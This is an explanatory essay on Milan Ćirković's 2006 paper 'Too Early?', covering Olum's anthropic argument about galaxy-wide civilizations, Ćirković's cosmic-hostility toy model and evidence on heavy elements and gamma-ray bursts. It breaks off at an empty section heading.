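# Milan Ćirković's "Too Early? On the Apparent Conflict of Astrobiology and Cosmology" (2006)

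## The puzzle: why are we not part of a galaxy-wide civilization?

*Too early?* (2006), by Milan Ćirković, is an eleven-page paper in the journal *Biology and Philosophy*. Ćirković, an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, wrote it to answer a puzzle posed by the cosmologist Ken Olum of Tufts University. If the universe is infinite and some civilizations have filled whole galaxies, then they contain almost all intelligent beings, and a randomly chosen being should expect to live in one, but humans do not. Ćirković answers that the universe used to be more hostile to life than it is now, so very few civilizations have become large so far.

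### Reasoning as a random observer

Olum and Ćirković both reason about observation selection effects, which are biases in evidence that arise because only situations containing observers can be observed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000), in *Cars in the next lane really do go faster*, illustrates one with traffic. He points out that drivers, who often suspect that the next lane is moving faster, are usually right, although two researchers had attributed the suspicion to psychological illusions. A slow lane is typically slow because it is crowded, so most drivers are in it. Suppose a stretch of road has 60 cars in the slow lane and 30 in the fast one. Two thirds of the drivers are then in the slow lane, and a driver with no other information should put the chance of being one of them at two thirds.

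That driver is using the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of one's reference class of observers. The reference class here is all drivers on the stretch. If one of the 30 vehicles in the fast lane is a coach with 50 people aboard, the fast lane holds 79 people and the other lane holds 60, so counting people instead of drivers gives the opposite answer. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, objects to the whole approach for this reason. He argues that a choice of reference class expresses no belief about the world, so it should not change anyone's beliefs about the world.

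### Olum's argument

Olum, in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), applies the rule to the entire universe. He starts from inflation, the theory that space expanded enormously fast in its first moments. In most versions inflation is eternal, meaning that it always continues somewhere, and it produces an infinite amount of space. Distant regions develop independently, so whatever the laws of physics allow happens in some of them. Some stars like the Sun formed billions of years before it, and estimates of the time needed to colonize a galaxy are typically much less than a billion years. Olum concludes that some civilizations have already filled their galaxies. He counts only observers who exist at present. This makes sense even across distant regions because an expanding universe has a shared measure of time, called cosmic time.

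The numbers are rough, and he means them to be cautious:

- A galaxy like ours has about 10¹¹ stars. If 1% of them have a planet fit for colonization, that makes 10⁹ planets.
- If each planet holds as many people as Earth, about 10¹⁰, a large civilization has 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁹ members. A small one, confined to its home planet, has 10¹⁰.
- Suppose 90% of existing civilizations are small. Out of every ten, the nine small ones have 9 × 10¹⁰ members between them and the large one has 10¹⁹.

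The share of observers who live in small civilizations is therefore

9 × 10¹⁰ / (10¹⁹ + 9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in 10⁸. Olum thinks 90% is generous, because a civilization should pass quickly from its beginnings either to extinction or to expansion, and a large one should last far longer than it took to grow.

The result does not depend much on that figure. If 99.9% of civilizations were small, only about one observer in a million would live in one. For small civilizations to contain even half of all observers, fewer than about one civilization in 10⁹ could be large. Olum adds that the odds of living in a small civilization are probably even lower. A civilization might spread over 10⁷ large galaxies, or capture most of each star's energy instead of the billionth that falls on an Earth-like planet, and so support 10⁹ times as many people per star. If even a tiny fraction of civilizations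 did either, they would contain most observers.

### Ten ways out

Olum lists ten possible solutions to the puzzle. Half of them question the reasoning, and the most drastic is to give up all anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from our position as observers. Olum replies that science could then never reject a theory whose predictions are statistical. His example is the Higgs particle, which physicists had not yet found. Experiments had excluded masses below 115 GeV with 95% confidence, because accelerators would have produced many of the particles if they were lighter. But their production is random, so in an infinite universe some civilization would detect none even if the mass were 75 GeV. Physicists on Earth can rule out 75 GeV only by assuming that they don't belong to such a civilization.

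Another proposal is to count civilizations instead of individuals, so that a galactic empire has the same weight as a civilization on a single planet. Olum answers with a thought experiment. You receive a letter inviting you to a study that places each participant in a group of either 10 or 1,000 people, with equal numbers of groups of each size. The odds are 100 to 1 that you will be in a large group, so finding yourself in a small one should make you wonder whether the letter described the study correctly, even after you discuss it with the other nine members.

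Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, later argued that counting civilizations and counting individuals can both be right, for different people. In their example, half the civilizations are large, with L citizens each, and half are small, with S citizens each. Each civilization has exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows the size of their own civilization. An astronomer should give even odds to living in a large civilization. An ordinary citizen should put the chance at L/(L+S), which is near certainty for Olum's populations. Their answers differ because they know different things about who they are. If this is correct, counting civilizations helps only people in the astronomer's position, and it is hard to see why readers of Olum's paper would be among them, since a civilization with 10⁹ inhabited planets presumably has more than one cosmologist.

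One objection is that we should compare ourselves only with observers who think about the puzzle, and members of large civilizations may not, because their distant ancestors solved it. Olum replies that civilizations that have found the Higgs particle no longer wonder about its mass either, so leaving them out would make the Higgs inference fail again. He also considers counting observers from all times, but this makes the problem worse because large civilizations keep growing. The last objection of this kind is that advanced civilizations consist of one vast individual, or of beings too strange to belong in our reference class. Olum grants that this may be usual, but some civilizations might colonize a galaxy without changing their nature, and the problem would return if only about one in a billion did so.

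Only one possible solution concerns cosmology, namely that the universe may be finite. Olum considers the evidence for inflation good, and says that even inflation that is not eternal usually produces a universe far larger than the visible part. If one civilization in ten becomes large, a large one is likely to exist once the whole universe contains more than about ten civilizations.

The remaining explanations concern civilizations themselves. War, natural disaster, technological accident or lack of interest may keep almost all of them from becoming large. Olum can imagine each of these stopping many civilizations, but not all except one in a billion. Some unknown obstacle may also make colonization impossible, though he sees nothing in foreseeable technology that would rule colonization out. Finally, several causes may combine. If there were nine independent hurdles and one civilization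 in ten cleared each, the fraction that became large would be the required 10⁻⁹. Olum calls this perhaps the best explanation available, but he names only four candidate hurdles. Four would let one civilization in 10,000 become large, which is still far too many.

Humans might also be a "lost colony" that belongs to a large civilization without knowing it. Olum objects that unified civilizations would expand faster than ones that split into isolated colonies, so they would still contain most individuals. In *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture*, the physicist Beatriz Gato-Rivera defends a related idea in which Earth is not a colony but lies inside the territory of an advanced civilization that leaves it alone, much as mountain gorillas live in a reserve without knowing about the country around it. Such civilizations would camouflage their planets, which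 would explain why we have not detected them with telescopes. Gato-Rivera accepts that humans would then be atypical observers, so the proposal does not make our position any more probable. It also relies on concealment that would be very hard to test.

### The Fermi paradox and the infinite universe

Ćirković regards Olum's problem as a generalized form of the Fermi paradox, the question of why we see no trace of extraterrestrial civilizations although they have had ample time to spread. To connect the two, he redefines a civilization as all the intelligent observers who are currently in contact with one another. Humans are in contact only with humans, so by this definition too they belong to a small civilization, which is improbable. Contact with a large alien civilization would make ours large and remove the improbability. Ćirković says that in most cases a solution to Olum's problem will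 also resolve the Fermi paradox.

An early reply to Olum also depended on definitions. In *Defining civilization utilizing anthropic reasoning*, Pimbblet noted that humans are typical if one counts only observers known from direct observation. That is true, but such a count leaves out the beings whose existence Olum infers from inflation.

In the published version of his paper, Ćirković explains how the two problems still differ. Most statements of the Fermi paradox do not mention numbers of observers. A civilization could explore the galaxy with self-replicating robotic probes, which need not be intelligent. Such probes strengthen the Fermi paradox because they could be here even if their makers had stayed at home. They do not strengthen Olum's problem, since unthinking probes would add no observers. The preprint of *Too Early?* lacks this passage and gives the converse case instead: if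 large civilizations consist of very few individuals, Olum's problem disappears but the Fermi paradox remains. Ćirković concludes that the Fermi paradox is more general, while Olum's problem is more precise because it allows calculation.

Fermi's question and Olum's also differ in scale. Gato-Rivera (2006), in *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World Cosmologies*, argues that inflation has no bearing on the Fermi paradox because even the Andromeda galaxy, more than two million light years away, is too far for visits, so only the ages of stars in our own galaxy matter. This seems right, and it means that an explanation of why our galaxy in particular is empty could answer Fermi's question without answering Olum's, which is about where observers live throughout the universe.

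Another objection concerns the infinities in Olum's argument. His fraction is a ratio of two infinite numbers, which has no definite value. Olum handles this by counting observers inside a very large sphere and letting the sphere grow. A finitist, who holds with Aristotle that infinities exist only potentially, would reject that last step. Ćirković compares the resulting ratio to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge, so the probability would be undefined instead of 10⁻⁸. He sets this objection aside as less interesting than an answer based on cosmic evolution.

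Proportions in an infinite set depend on the order in which its members are counted, which is a worry even for people who are not finitists. Half of the whole numbers are odd when they are listed in their usual order, but two thirds are odd if two odd numbers follow each even one, even though both lists contain the same numbers. Cosmologists call this difficulty the measure problem, and Garriga and Vilenkin note that probabilities in an eternally inflating universe are sensitive to how one cuts off the count. The problem persists, and *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) still sets it aside and considers only universes that are huge but finite. Assuming a finite universe would not avoid Olum's argument, though, because a finite universe with enough civilizations produces the same mismatch. Ćirković says only that nobody can yet calculate how large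 it would have to be.

### Is there a puzzle at all?

Ho and Monton (2004), in *Anthropic reasoning does not conflict with observation*, deny that Olum has found any conflict. They imagine Barb, who measures her living space and gets 917.354628 square feet. Fewer than one observer in a billion has a home of exactly that size, yet Barb would be foolish to conclude that something is wrong with her theories, because any other figure would have been just as improbable. The same reasoning applies to Blaine, who lives in a civilization that has colonized exactly 17,000 galaxies. Anyone can find some way of dividing up observers that puts them in a tiny minority.

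Ho and Monton also object to Olum's rule that a theory must be rejected when its predictions fail at the level of one in a billion. If a radioactive atom with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of decaying in the next five minutes decayed after three, nobody would abandon quantum mechanics. The decay would count against quantum mechanics only if there were a rival, say a Theory X on which all such atoms must decay within five minutes, and even then the conclusion would depend on how plausible Theory X was beforehand. Likewise, our living in a small civilization may favour a Theory Y on which all civilizations are small. Ho and Monton consider this ordinary theory comparison.

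They are right that improbability alone refutes nothing, and Olum states his conclusion too strongly. But he can accept the point and keep most of his argument. Nobody drew the division between "small" and "large" around the human case after looking at it, the way Barb's seventh and eighth digits were picked out. People had been asking whether civilizations spread across galaxies since Fermi raised the question in 1950. The chapter *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, from Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), gives examples of the difference between improbable and surprising events. Every sequence of 100 coin tosses has the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰, yet 100 heads makes people suspect the coin and a patternless sequence does not. One person winning a lottery with a billion tickets is unremarkable, while one person winning three lotteries with a thousand tickets each suggests fraud. The chapter cites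 a condition from the philosopher Paul Horwich: an improbable event is surprising only if some alternative view, not too implausible at the start, would have made it likely. Bostrom doubts that any theory of surprise can settle disputes about anthropic reasoning, but rival theories can be compared without one.

Unlike Barb, Olum has such an alternative, which is that large civilizations are extremely rare. On that hypothesis nearly every observer lives in a small civilization, while on Olum's original assumptions about nine in a billion do. Finding ourselves in a small civilization therefore favours rarity by a factor of roughly 10⁸. Someone who initially gave rarity one chance in a million would end up favouring it by about 110 to 1. Ho and Monton's remark about prior plausibility still holds, but with a factor that large, rarity would need a very low prior to remain improbable.

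All this assumes that humans may treat themselves as randomly chosen observers. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, call that the selection fallacy, because no physical process picked us at random. Azhar and colleagues reply by imagining five clones who wake in identical rooms. Each clone has two numbers from 1 to 5, one for the order of creation and one assigned by lot. Only the second number was randomly selected, but the clones cannot tell which number is which, and a bet on either at the same odds pays equally well on average. So ignorance seems to be enough to justify reasoning as if one were randomly chosen, even if no random selection took place.

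The clones, however, cannot tell themselves apart, whereas a human and a citizen of a galactic empire presumably can. Azhar and colleagues recommend a very narrow reference class, limited to observers who believe exactly the same things about themselves and their surroundings. By that standard, everyone in our class already believes they live in a small civilization, so there is nothing left to predict. Olum's improbable result appears only if we imagine that we have not yet looked at our surroundings. Garriga and Vilenkin do this in a similar case adapted from Hartle and Srednicki, in which someone knows only that they are an intelligent inhabitant of the Solar System, then looks out of the window and finds that they are on Earth rather than a heavily populated Jupiter.

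Their treatment of the case also depends on the self-indication assumption, which they adopt for the sake of argument. It says that one's own existence is a reason to favour theories with more observers. The hypothesis that Jupiter is populous then gains credibility from its numbers and loses it again when the observer looks out of the window and sees Earth. Neal shows that under both assumptions the reference class no longer matters, only the number of observers with exactly one's own evidence. In Olum's puzzle, this shrinks the evidence for rarity from a factor of 10⁸ to about 1.1, because out of every ten civilizations, his assumptions put 9 × 10¹⁰ people in small ones and the rarity hypothesis puts 10¹¹ there. Olum himself had defended self-indication in an earlier paper. But the assumption has the notorious drawback that it would also make a theory with ten trillion intelligent species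 a trillion times more credible than an equally plausible theory with ten, almost regardless of experiment. Azhar and colleagues reject it for that kind of reason. For anyone who rejects it, Olum's observation remains strong evidence that large civilizations are rare.

The fact that we are not part of a galaxy-wide civilization is not evidence for Theory Y as Ho and Monton state it, because in an infinite universe some civilizations become large if the laws of physics permit it. The rival hypothesis has to be that fewer than about one in 10⁹ civilizations has become large, and it needs a cause that could hold back nearly all of them at once. Ćirković looks for that cause in the physical history of the universe.

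## Ćirković's answer and its model, step by step

Olum headed one of his ten possible solutions "Infinitesimally few civilizations become large". Ćirković writes that the correct heading would be "Infinitesimally few civilizations have become large so far". He objects that Olum's present tense treats the whole history of the universe as a single moment, whereas conditions sufficient for something at one epoch may not be at another. He compares this timeless view to that of Parmenides, the Greek philosopher who denied that anything changes, and cites Nietzsche's complaint that philosophers turn things into mummies by removing their history. Yetman (2023), in *Annotated bibliography*, a survey of the philosophy of astrophysics, summarizes the charge as having a "dehistoricized" understanding of the universe.

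Olum restricted his count to observers who exist at present. Ćirković calls this reasonable, but points out that it introduces extra evidence, our knowledge of which epoch we live in. Nobody could have spoken of "observers who exist presently" before galaxies formed, and nobody will be able to once the universe has run out of usable energy. People who know which epoch they live in should also take into account what the universe has allowed up to that time.

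This does not yet answer Olum's argument, which already relies on civilizations with a head start of billions of years. "So far" helps only if those extra years were of little use to them. Ćirković thinks this was the case because the young universe had smaller amounts of the heavy elements that make up planets like Earth, and more catastrophes such as gamma-ray bursts. He calls the combined effect of all such conditions the hostility parameter.

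### Gradualism, buses and lotteries

Ćirković thinks the mistake behind the timeless view is gradualism, the nineteenth-century doctrine that no past process differed in quantity from its present-day state. (The preprint says "qualitatively or quantitatively", which is broader.) He blames the same doctrine for delaying the study of mass extinctions on Earth. Olum never endorses gradualism, but he assumes that a civilization around an early star would have had about the same prospects as one around a later star.

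Ćirković's *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* gives an example of how much such an assumption can matter. The Drake equation estimates how many civilizations in our galaxy we could communicate with. It multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions and by the average lifetime of a civilization. One of the fractions is the share of suitable planets on which life arises and becomes complex. Suppose this share was one in a million for the first 11 billion years of a 12-billion-year-old galaxy and has been 0.9 since then. The average over the galaxy's whole history is about 0.07, and using it in the equation would underestimate the present number of civilizations by a factor of more than ten.

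In the published version of *Too Early?*, Ćirković illustrates his alternative with a bus analogy. After a major traffic collapse, the chance that a bus reaches your stop in the next minute starts low and climbs back to its regular value, which you could work out from records covering many days. A passenger who has seen no bus shortly after the collapse has no reason to think the records are wrong. Ćirković notes that the comparison is imperfect because the galaxy had always been dead before, so it had no earlier normal state to return to.

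Ćirković attributes the absence of large civilizations so far to processes that are systematic and, on average, predictable. Astronomers cannot say where the next gamma-ray burst will occur, for example, but they can establish that bursts are becoming rarer. He distinguishes this "not yet" from that of a lottery player, who faces the same odds in every draw and has simply been unlucky. If large civilizations were missing only by luck, our position would be as improbable as Olum says. A cause that held back nearly all civilizations would make our situation unsurprising, so this is the right kind of answer to Olum. But the cause has to be strong enough, and we need the model to judge whether it is.

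### The equations

Ćirković offers what physicists call a toy model, a deliberately simple one meant to illustrate a point. Its first equation gives the probability that a small civilization becomes a large one:

p_l(t) = p_l0 [1 − exp(−t/τ)]

- t is cosmic time, counted from some suitable starting point such as the formation of galaxies.
- p_l(t) is the probability at time t.
- p_l0 is the "standard" probability, which p_l(t) approaches as the hostile conditions fade. On Olum's assumptions it is at least 0.1.
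- τ is the hostility timescale, which sets how slowly those conditions fade.

The probability is zero at the start. It reaches 63% of its standard value when t equals τ, and 95% when t is three times τ.

The second equation gives the fraction of observers who live in large civilizations:

f(t) = p_l n_l / [p_l n_l + (1 − p_l) n_s]

Here n_l is the average number of observers in a large civilization and n_s the average number in a small one. Ćirković uses Olum's values of 10¹⁹ and 10¹⁰. He starts from a representative volume of space with N₀ habitable sites, but N₀ multiplies every term and cancels. The equation treats the probability of becoming large as the share of civilizations that are large at time t. It also assumes that every site holds either a large civilization or a small one, so it leaves out empty planets. Ćirković calls his assumption about the sites unrealistic and says he chose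 it to stay close to Olum's scenario.

Putting the first equation into the second, and dropping a negligible term, gives

f(t) ≈ n_l / (n_l + n_s / (p_l0 [1 − exp(−t/τ)]))

The dropped term is p_l0 n_s, which the published version misprints as p_l0 n_l.

### Three options

Because n_l is a billion times n_s, the fraction f is very close to 1 unless something makes p_l tiny. Ćirković concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

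1. f(t) is near 1, so almost all observers live in large civilizations.
2. p_l0 is near 0, so almost no civilization ever becomes large.
3. exp(−t/τ) is near 1, so the universe is still at an early stage of its recovery.

The first option is the situation that Olum finds paradoxical. Ćirković links it to the idea that we belong to a large civilization without knowing it, which he considers implausible. The second would be true if civilizations destroyed themselves or lost interest in interstellar travel, but he doubts, as Olum does, that this could stop practically all of them. He therefore prefers the third option, which he calls "something entirely new". It conflicts with no observation, and it requires no guesses about alien societies because a physical process affects everyone in the same way.

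The preference is reasonable to a point, because a burst of radiation does not depend on politics. But "near 0" and "near 1" are vague, and the model is precise enough to calculate how near the values have to be.

### How long would τ have to be?

Ćirković never puts a value of τ into his equations, so the calculations below are not his. They use only his formula and Olum's numbers.

Suppose we require only that half of all observers live in small civilizations, so that our own position is as likely as not. Then p_l n_l must equal (1 − p_l) n_s, which makes p_l about 10⁻⁹. With p_l0 = 0.1, the bracket 1 − exp(−t/τ) must be about 10⁻⁸. When t/τ is very small, the bracket is almost equal to t/τ, so t/τ must also be about 10⁻⁸. If t is 10¹⁰ years, roughly the age of the galaxy, τ must be about 10¹⁸ years.

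Shorter timescales do much less:

| τ in years | t/τ | Share of civilizations that are large | Share of observers in small civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁹ | 2 | 0.086 | 1 in 10⁸ |
| 10¹⁰ | 1 | 0.063 | 1 in 7 × 10⁷ |
| 10¹¹ | 0.1 | 0.0095 | 1 in 10⁷ |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 2 |

For Ćirković's answer to work, τ has to be not just much greater than t but about a hundred million times greater, so that exp(−t/τ) is 0.99999999. If τ were only ten times the age of the galaxy, most people would still accept that the universe is at an early stage, and exp(−t/τ) would be 0.90, which is fairly near 1. But only about one observer in 10⁷ would then live in a small civilization, compared with one in 10⁸ on Olum's original assumptions.

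Ćirković suggests only one process as a measure of τ, the decline in the rate of gamma-ray bursts, and it is far too fast to solve Olum's problem. In *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009) take the burst rate to decline with a timescale of 5 billion years in a galaxy 12 billion years old. That makes exp(−t/τ) about 0.09, so p_l would already have reached 91% of its standard value and Olum's problem would be almost unchanged. Annis, in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*, uses a timescale of 2.5 billion years, which would help even less.

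Setting τ to 10¹⁸ years has a different drawback. The longest-lived stars, small red ones, burn for up to 10¹³ years according to Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*. Even when the universe reached that age, only one civilization in a million would be large. So large civilizations would be very rare for as long as stars burn, which is very close to the second option that Ćirković wanted to avoid. He also names no physical process that takes anything like 10¹⁸ years to fade.

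The options could be combined. If p_l0 were 10⁻⁴ instead of 0.1, a τ of 10¹⁵ years would be enough. In the preprint, Ćirković allows for something like this, saying that cosmic evolution is a large part of the explanation and that local factors, such as the loss of individuality in advanced civilizations, would account for the rest. On this model, however, cosmic evolution is only a small part, because a τ of ten times the galaxy's age supplies one factor of ten and the local factors would have to supply the other seven.

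### Several steps

Ćirković suggests making the model more realistic by allowing the development of a large civilization to involve several critical transitions, each with its own hostility timescale τ_i. The single factor 1 − exp(−t/τ) then becomes a product of n such factors, one for each transition. He claims that Olum's problem disappears as long as at least one τ_i is much greater than t. He accepts that this condition will eventually fail and the problem will return, but expects that to happen in the distant cosmological future.

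As stated, the condition is too weak because a single slow step would still need a timescale of about 10¹⁸ years. Several moderately slow steps work better because their effects multiply. If each τ_i is ten times t, each bracket is about 0.095, and eight of them multiply to about 7 × 10⁻⁹. About 60% of observers would then live in small civilizations. Eight transitions are a lot, but not absurdly many given the long list of critical steps in evolution.

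Ćirković's examples of steps come too early to change f. They are the transitions from simple to complex life, from complex life to intelligence, and from intelligence to a small technological civilization, all of which come before a small civilization exists. If they are difficult, there will be fewer small and large civilizations, in the same proportion. Let q be the fraction of sites that reach a small civilization. The number of large civilizations is then N₀ q p_l and the number of small ones is N₀ q (1 − p_l), so q cancels from f just as N₀ did. If seven of the eight steps came before the small-civilization stage, they would make civilizations about 14 million times rarer without changing the chance that a given observer lives in a small one.

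Only steps between a small civilization and a large one change that chance. Olum's examples of hurdles, which are nuclear war, dangerous nanotechnology, loss of individuality and unwillingness to colonize, are of this kind because they affect civilizations that already exist. But they are also the sort of social explanation that Ćirković hoped to avoid. His physical causes mostly act earlier. A shortage of heavy elements prevents planets from forming, and a gamma-ray burst interrupts the evolution of animals. Annis says that bursts are unlikely to kill an advanced civilization and keep the galaxy empty by preventing intelligence from evolving. If so, bursts do not belong in p_l, even in the one-step model.

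### A threshold instead of a curve

Ćirković can fairly reply to much of this that he never meant the equation to be taken literally, since he calls the toy model "certainly not realistic". The shape of its curve is also odd for his purpose. The curve is very gradual, although he wants to discard gradualism. It rises fastest at the very beginning, when the universe was supposedly most hostile, and levels off later. If the early universe was hostile, one would expect the probability to stay close to zero for a long time and then rise.

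His other papers describe a more abrupt change. Ćirković writes that sharp steps like the one in his Drake-equation example "seem inescapable" if the galaxy is to pass from a nearly lifeless phase to an inhabited one. Vukotić and Ćirković (2007), in *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology*, simulated a galaxy in which catastrophes could reset evolution on its planets. When each catastrophe had a 99% chance of resetting any given planet, the number of planets that had produced intelligence stayed level for long periods between rises.

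An abrupt change can also keep the early steps from cancelling. A civilization needs time to spread, so today's large civilizations must have begun earlier than most of the small ones. Suppose it takes 10⁸ years to fill a galaxy. If the obstacles to life fade slowly, as on Ćirković's curve with a long τ, conditions 10⁸ years ago were only about 1% worse than they are now, and the delay makes little difference. If the obstacles disappeared suddenly less than 10⁸ years ago, nearly every existing civilization is too young to have spread. *Too Early?* mentions this possibility only in passing, when it cites Annis's idea of catastrophes that reset evolutionary clocks. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) explains that the relevant time is the time since the last reset, which can be much shorter than the age of the galaxy.

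This effect could be much stronger with the step in the Drake-equation example, although Ćirković did not apply that step to Olum's problem. Suppose that equal numbers of planets become ready for complex life in every billion years, and that the civilizations they produce survive. There would be about 80,000 civilizations from the last billion years for each one from the 11 billion hostile years. If a tenth of the old ones have become large and none of the recent ones has had time to, about one civilization in 800,000 is large. Small civilizations then contain about one observer in 1,200. That is far more than one in 10⁸, but our position would still be surprising. If the early success rate had been one in a billion instead of one in a million, small civilizations would contain nearly half of all observers.

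A threshold can work where the published curve fails, but only if the change was recent and happened at about the same cosmic time almost everywhere. It must be recent because a billion years is longer than most estimates of the time needed to colonize a galaxy, and Ćirković notes that a later transition explains the Fermi paradox better. The timing must be similar across galaxies because Olum's count includes all of them, and one galaxy that became safe early and filled up would contain as many observers as a billion civilizations like ours.

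## Has the galaxy become safer for life?

Astronomers have studied both of the physical changes that Ćirković relies on, the build-up of heavy elements and the decline in gamma-ray bursts.

### The ages of Earth-like planets

The big bang produced hydrogen and helium but almost none of the iron, silicon and oxygen that make up a planet like Earth. Those elements formed later, inside stars. Ćirković argues that the early shortage mattered. He puts the median age of our galaxy's Earth-like planets at 6.4 ± 0.9 billion years and writes that earlier conditions were far less favourable.

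He credits the figure to *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life* (Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson, 2004). But Lineweaver had already published it in 2001, in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, as an average for the whole universe, not a median for our galaxy. A later census, *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016), also attributes the universe-wide average to the 2001 paper. According to *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015), the 2004 paper estimated that stars that might harbour complex life are, on average, only about 1 billion years older than the Sun.

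Lineweaver assumed that a star can have too many or too few heavy elements to host Earth-like planets. Stars rich in these elements often have giant planets in close orbits, which probably destroyed any smaller planets while moving inwards. He compared 32 stars that have such giants with ordinary Sun-like stars nearby. About 5% of stars with the Sun's share of heavy elements have a close-in giant, compared with more than 95% of stars with over two and a half times that share. He had less evidence for stars poor in heavy elements, so he assumed that the chance of forming an Earth-like planet is zero at a tenth of the Sun's share and rises in proportion from there. He then combined these probabilities with the history of star formation.

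On this estimate, Earth-like planets began to form about 1.5 billion years after the first stars. They are on average 1.8 billion years older than Earth, and 74 ± 9% of them formed before it.

This is poor evidence for Ćirković's answer. If the typical Earth-like planet is 6.4 billion years old, about half of them already existed 6.4 billion years ago. The shortage of heavy elements delayed the first planets, but it had largely ended before Earth formed. Vukotić and Ćirković themselves say that the age gap between these planets and Earth makes the Fermi paradox "even more disturbing". *Fermi's Paradox* compares this gap of nearly 2 billion years with the 1 to 100 million years that a civilization might need to colonize the galaxy, and concludes that, under simple assumptions, millions of planets would have civilizations a billion years old.

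Later observations make the shortage look even less important. Gowanlock's *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy* (2016) cites NASA's Kepler space telescope, which found Earth-sized planets around stars with widely varying amounts of heavy elements, including small amounts. Lineweaver had warned that his lower limit might be too high. If so, many Earth-like planets could be older still, and Ćirković's case would depend mainly on gamma-ray bursts.

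### What a burst does to a planet

Gamma-ray bursts are the brightest known explosions. Long bursts, which last more than two seconds, come from the collapse of massive stars, and shorter ones probably come from mergers of compact objects such as neutron stars. Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, find that long bursts pose nearly all the danger because they release far more energy.

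Most of the harm from a gamma-ray burst is indirect. Gamma rays split nitrogen molecules in the upper atmosphere, and the nitrogen atoms combine with oxygen to form nitric oxide, which destroys ozone. A burst usually hits only one side of a planet, but winds spread the damage to the other side. Much more ultraviolet light from the planet's star then reaches the surface for up to a decade. It can kill plankton, which support the marine food chain. The reactions also produce nitrogen dioxide, which blocks some visible sunlight and cools the climate.

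Most studies set the threshold for a mass extinction at a dose of 100 kilojoules per square metre, roughly the energy sunlight delivers in a minute or two. According to several of them, this dose destroys 91% of the ozone. Gowanlock points out that 91% is a local maximum at an altitude of 32 kilometres, and that the global average is 36%. A 36% loss may still be enough for a mass extinction, according to the review *Galactic Effects on Habitability* (2018).

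Ćirković's argument depends most on the distance at which a gamma-ray burst is lethal. In *Cosmic Irony*, he gives the "lethality zone" for complex life a radius of about 46,000 light years, a figure from a 2002 paper by Scalo and Wheeler. At that range, one burst could affect most of the galaxy. More recent studies use much shorter distances. *The best place and time to live in the Milky Way* (Spinelli, Ghirlanda and colleagues, 2020) puts the lethal distance of a typical burst at about 3,300 light years, and Gowanlock uses 6,500. Even a circle with a radius of 6,500 light years covers less than 2% of the area of a disc 100,000 light years across. A burst also sends its energy out in two narrow beams, so it misses most planets within the lethal distance.

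### How dangerous is the Milky Way?

Piran and Jimenez calculate a 50% chance that a lethal gamma-ray burst hit Earth in the last 500 million years, and a more than 90% chance that one did in the last 5 billion. About 40% of the planets in the Milky Way would receive a lethal dose in a billion years, with the greatest danger near the crowded centre. These estimates already include a tenfold reduction because the Milky Way is rich in heavy elements, and long bursts mostly occur in small galaxies that are poor in them. The build-up of heavy elements may therefore have helped life both by supplying material for planets and by making bursts rarer.

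Astronomers are still unsure how much rarer bursts have become, because they do not fully understand which stars produce them. Gowanlock therefore ran two simulations of the Milky Way. In one, bursts follow star formation, and their rate stays fairly constant throughout the galaxy's history. In the other, only stars poor in heavy elements produce them, so the rate starts high and then falls. At the Sun's distance from the centre, about 65% of stars avoid a lethal burst over the last billion years in the first simulation and about 90% in the second. In both, about 30% avoid one over the last 5 billion years.

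Researchers also disagree about whether the wider universe has become safer. Piran and Jimenez conclude that life like that on Earth could not have existed more than about 5 billion years ago, which would support Ćirković's argument. But their limit depends on how often life can recover. In *Can life survive Gamma-Ray Bursts in the high-redshift universe?* (2015), Li and Zhang note that advanced life returned within 65 million years of the dinosaurs' extinction, so life might tolerate a lethal burst every 50 million years. *Exploring the Cosmic Evolution of Habitability with Galaxy Merger Trees* (2017) finds that the early universe was extremely hostile, but estimates that 4 to 5 billion years ago only half of all stellar mass received a dangerous dose of radiation in any 200-million-year period. It also cites Gobat and Hong, who think average habitability has hardly changed in 8 billion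 years.

Spinelli and colleagues, who include supernovae as well as gamma-ray bursts, find that the Milky Way's outskirts were its safest region until about 6 billion years ago. In the last 4 billion years, the safest region has been between 6,500 and 26,000 light years from the centre. Two to five long bursts sterilized the outskirts in the last 500 million years. They also say that their results confirm a leading role for a burst in the late Ordovician extinction, about 445 million years ago. That seems too strong, since the rate of bursts can make one likely but can't show that it caused a particular extinction.

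In the newest study, *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026) give bursts a smaller role. They examine when a burst could have ended the line of animals that led to humans. Earth had no substantial ozone layer to lose before about 540 million years ago. Our ancestors then lived under water until some 350 to 375 million years ago, and they were active mainly at night for much of the age of the dinosaurs. That leaves 100 to 200 million years in which they were seriously exposed. Sade and colleagues estimate that evolution would recover from a lethal burst within about 100 million years, so bursts could stall evolution only if they came more often than once every 100 to 200 million years. They conclude that bursts do little to explain the Fermi paradox.

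This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because it is based on a single lineage that we already know survived. Overall, the evidence supports only part of Ćirković's claim. The galaxy was probably more dangerous in its first few billion years, but whether it has become safer in the last five billion is much less clear. Nothing in these studies suggests a barrier that stopped all but one civilization in a billion.

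### Annis's phase transition

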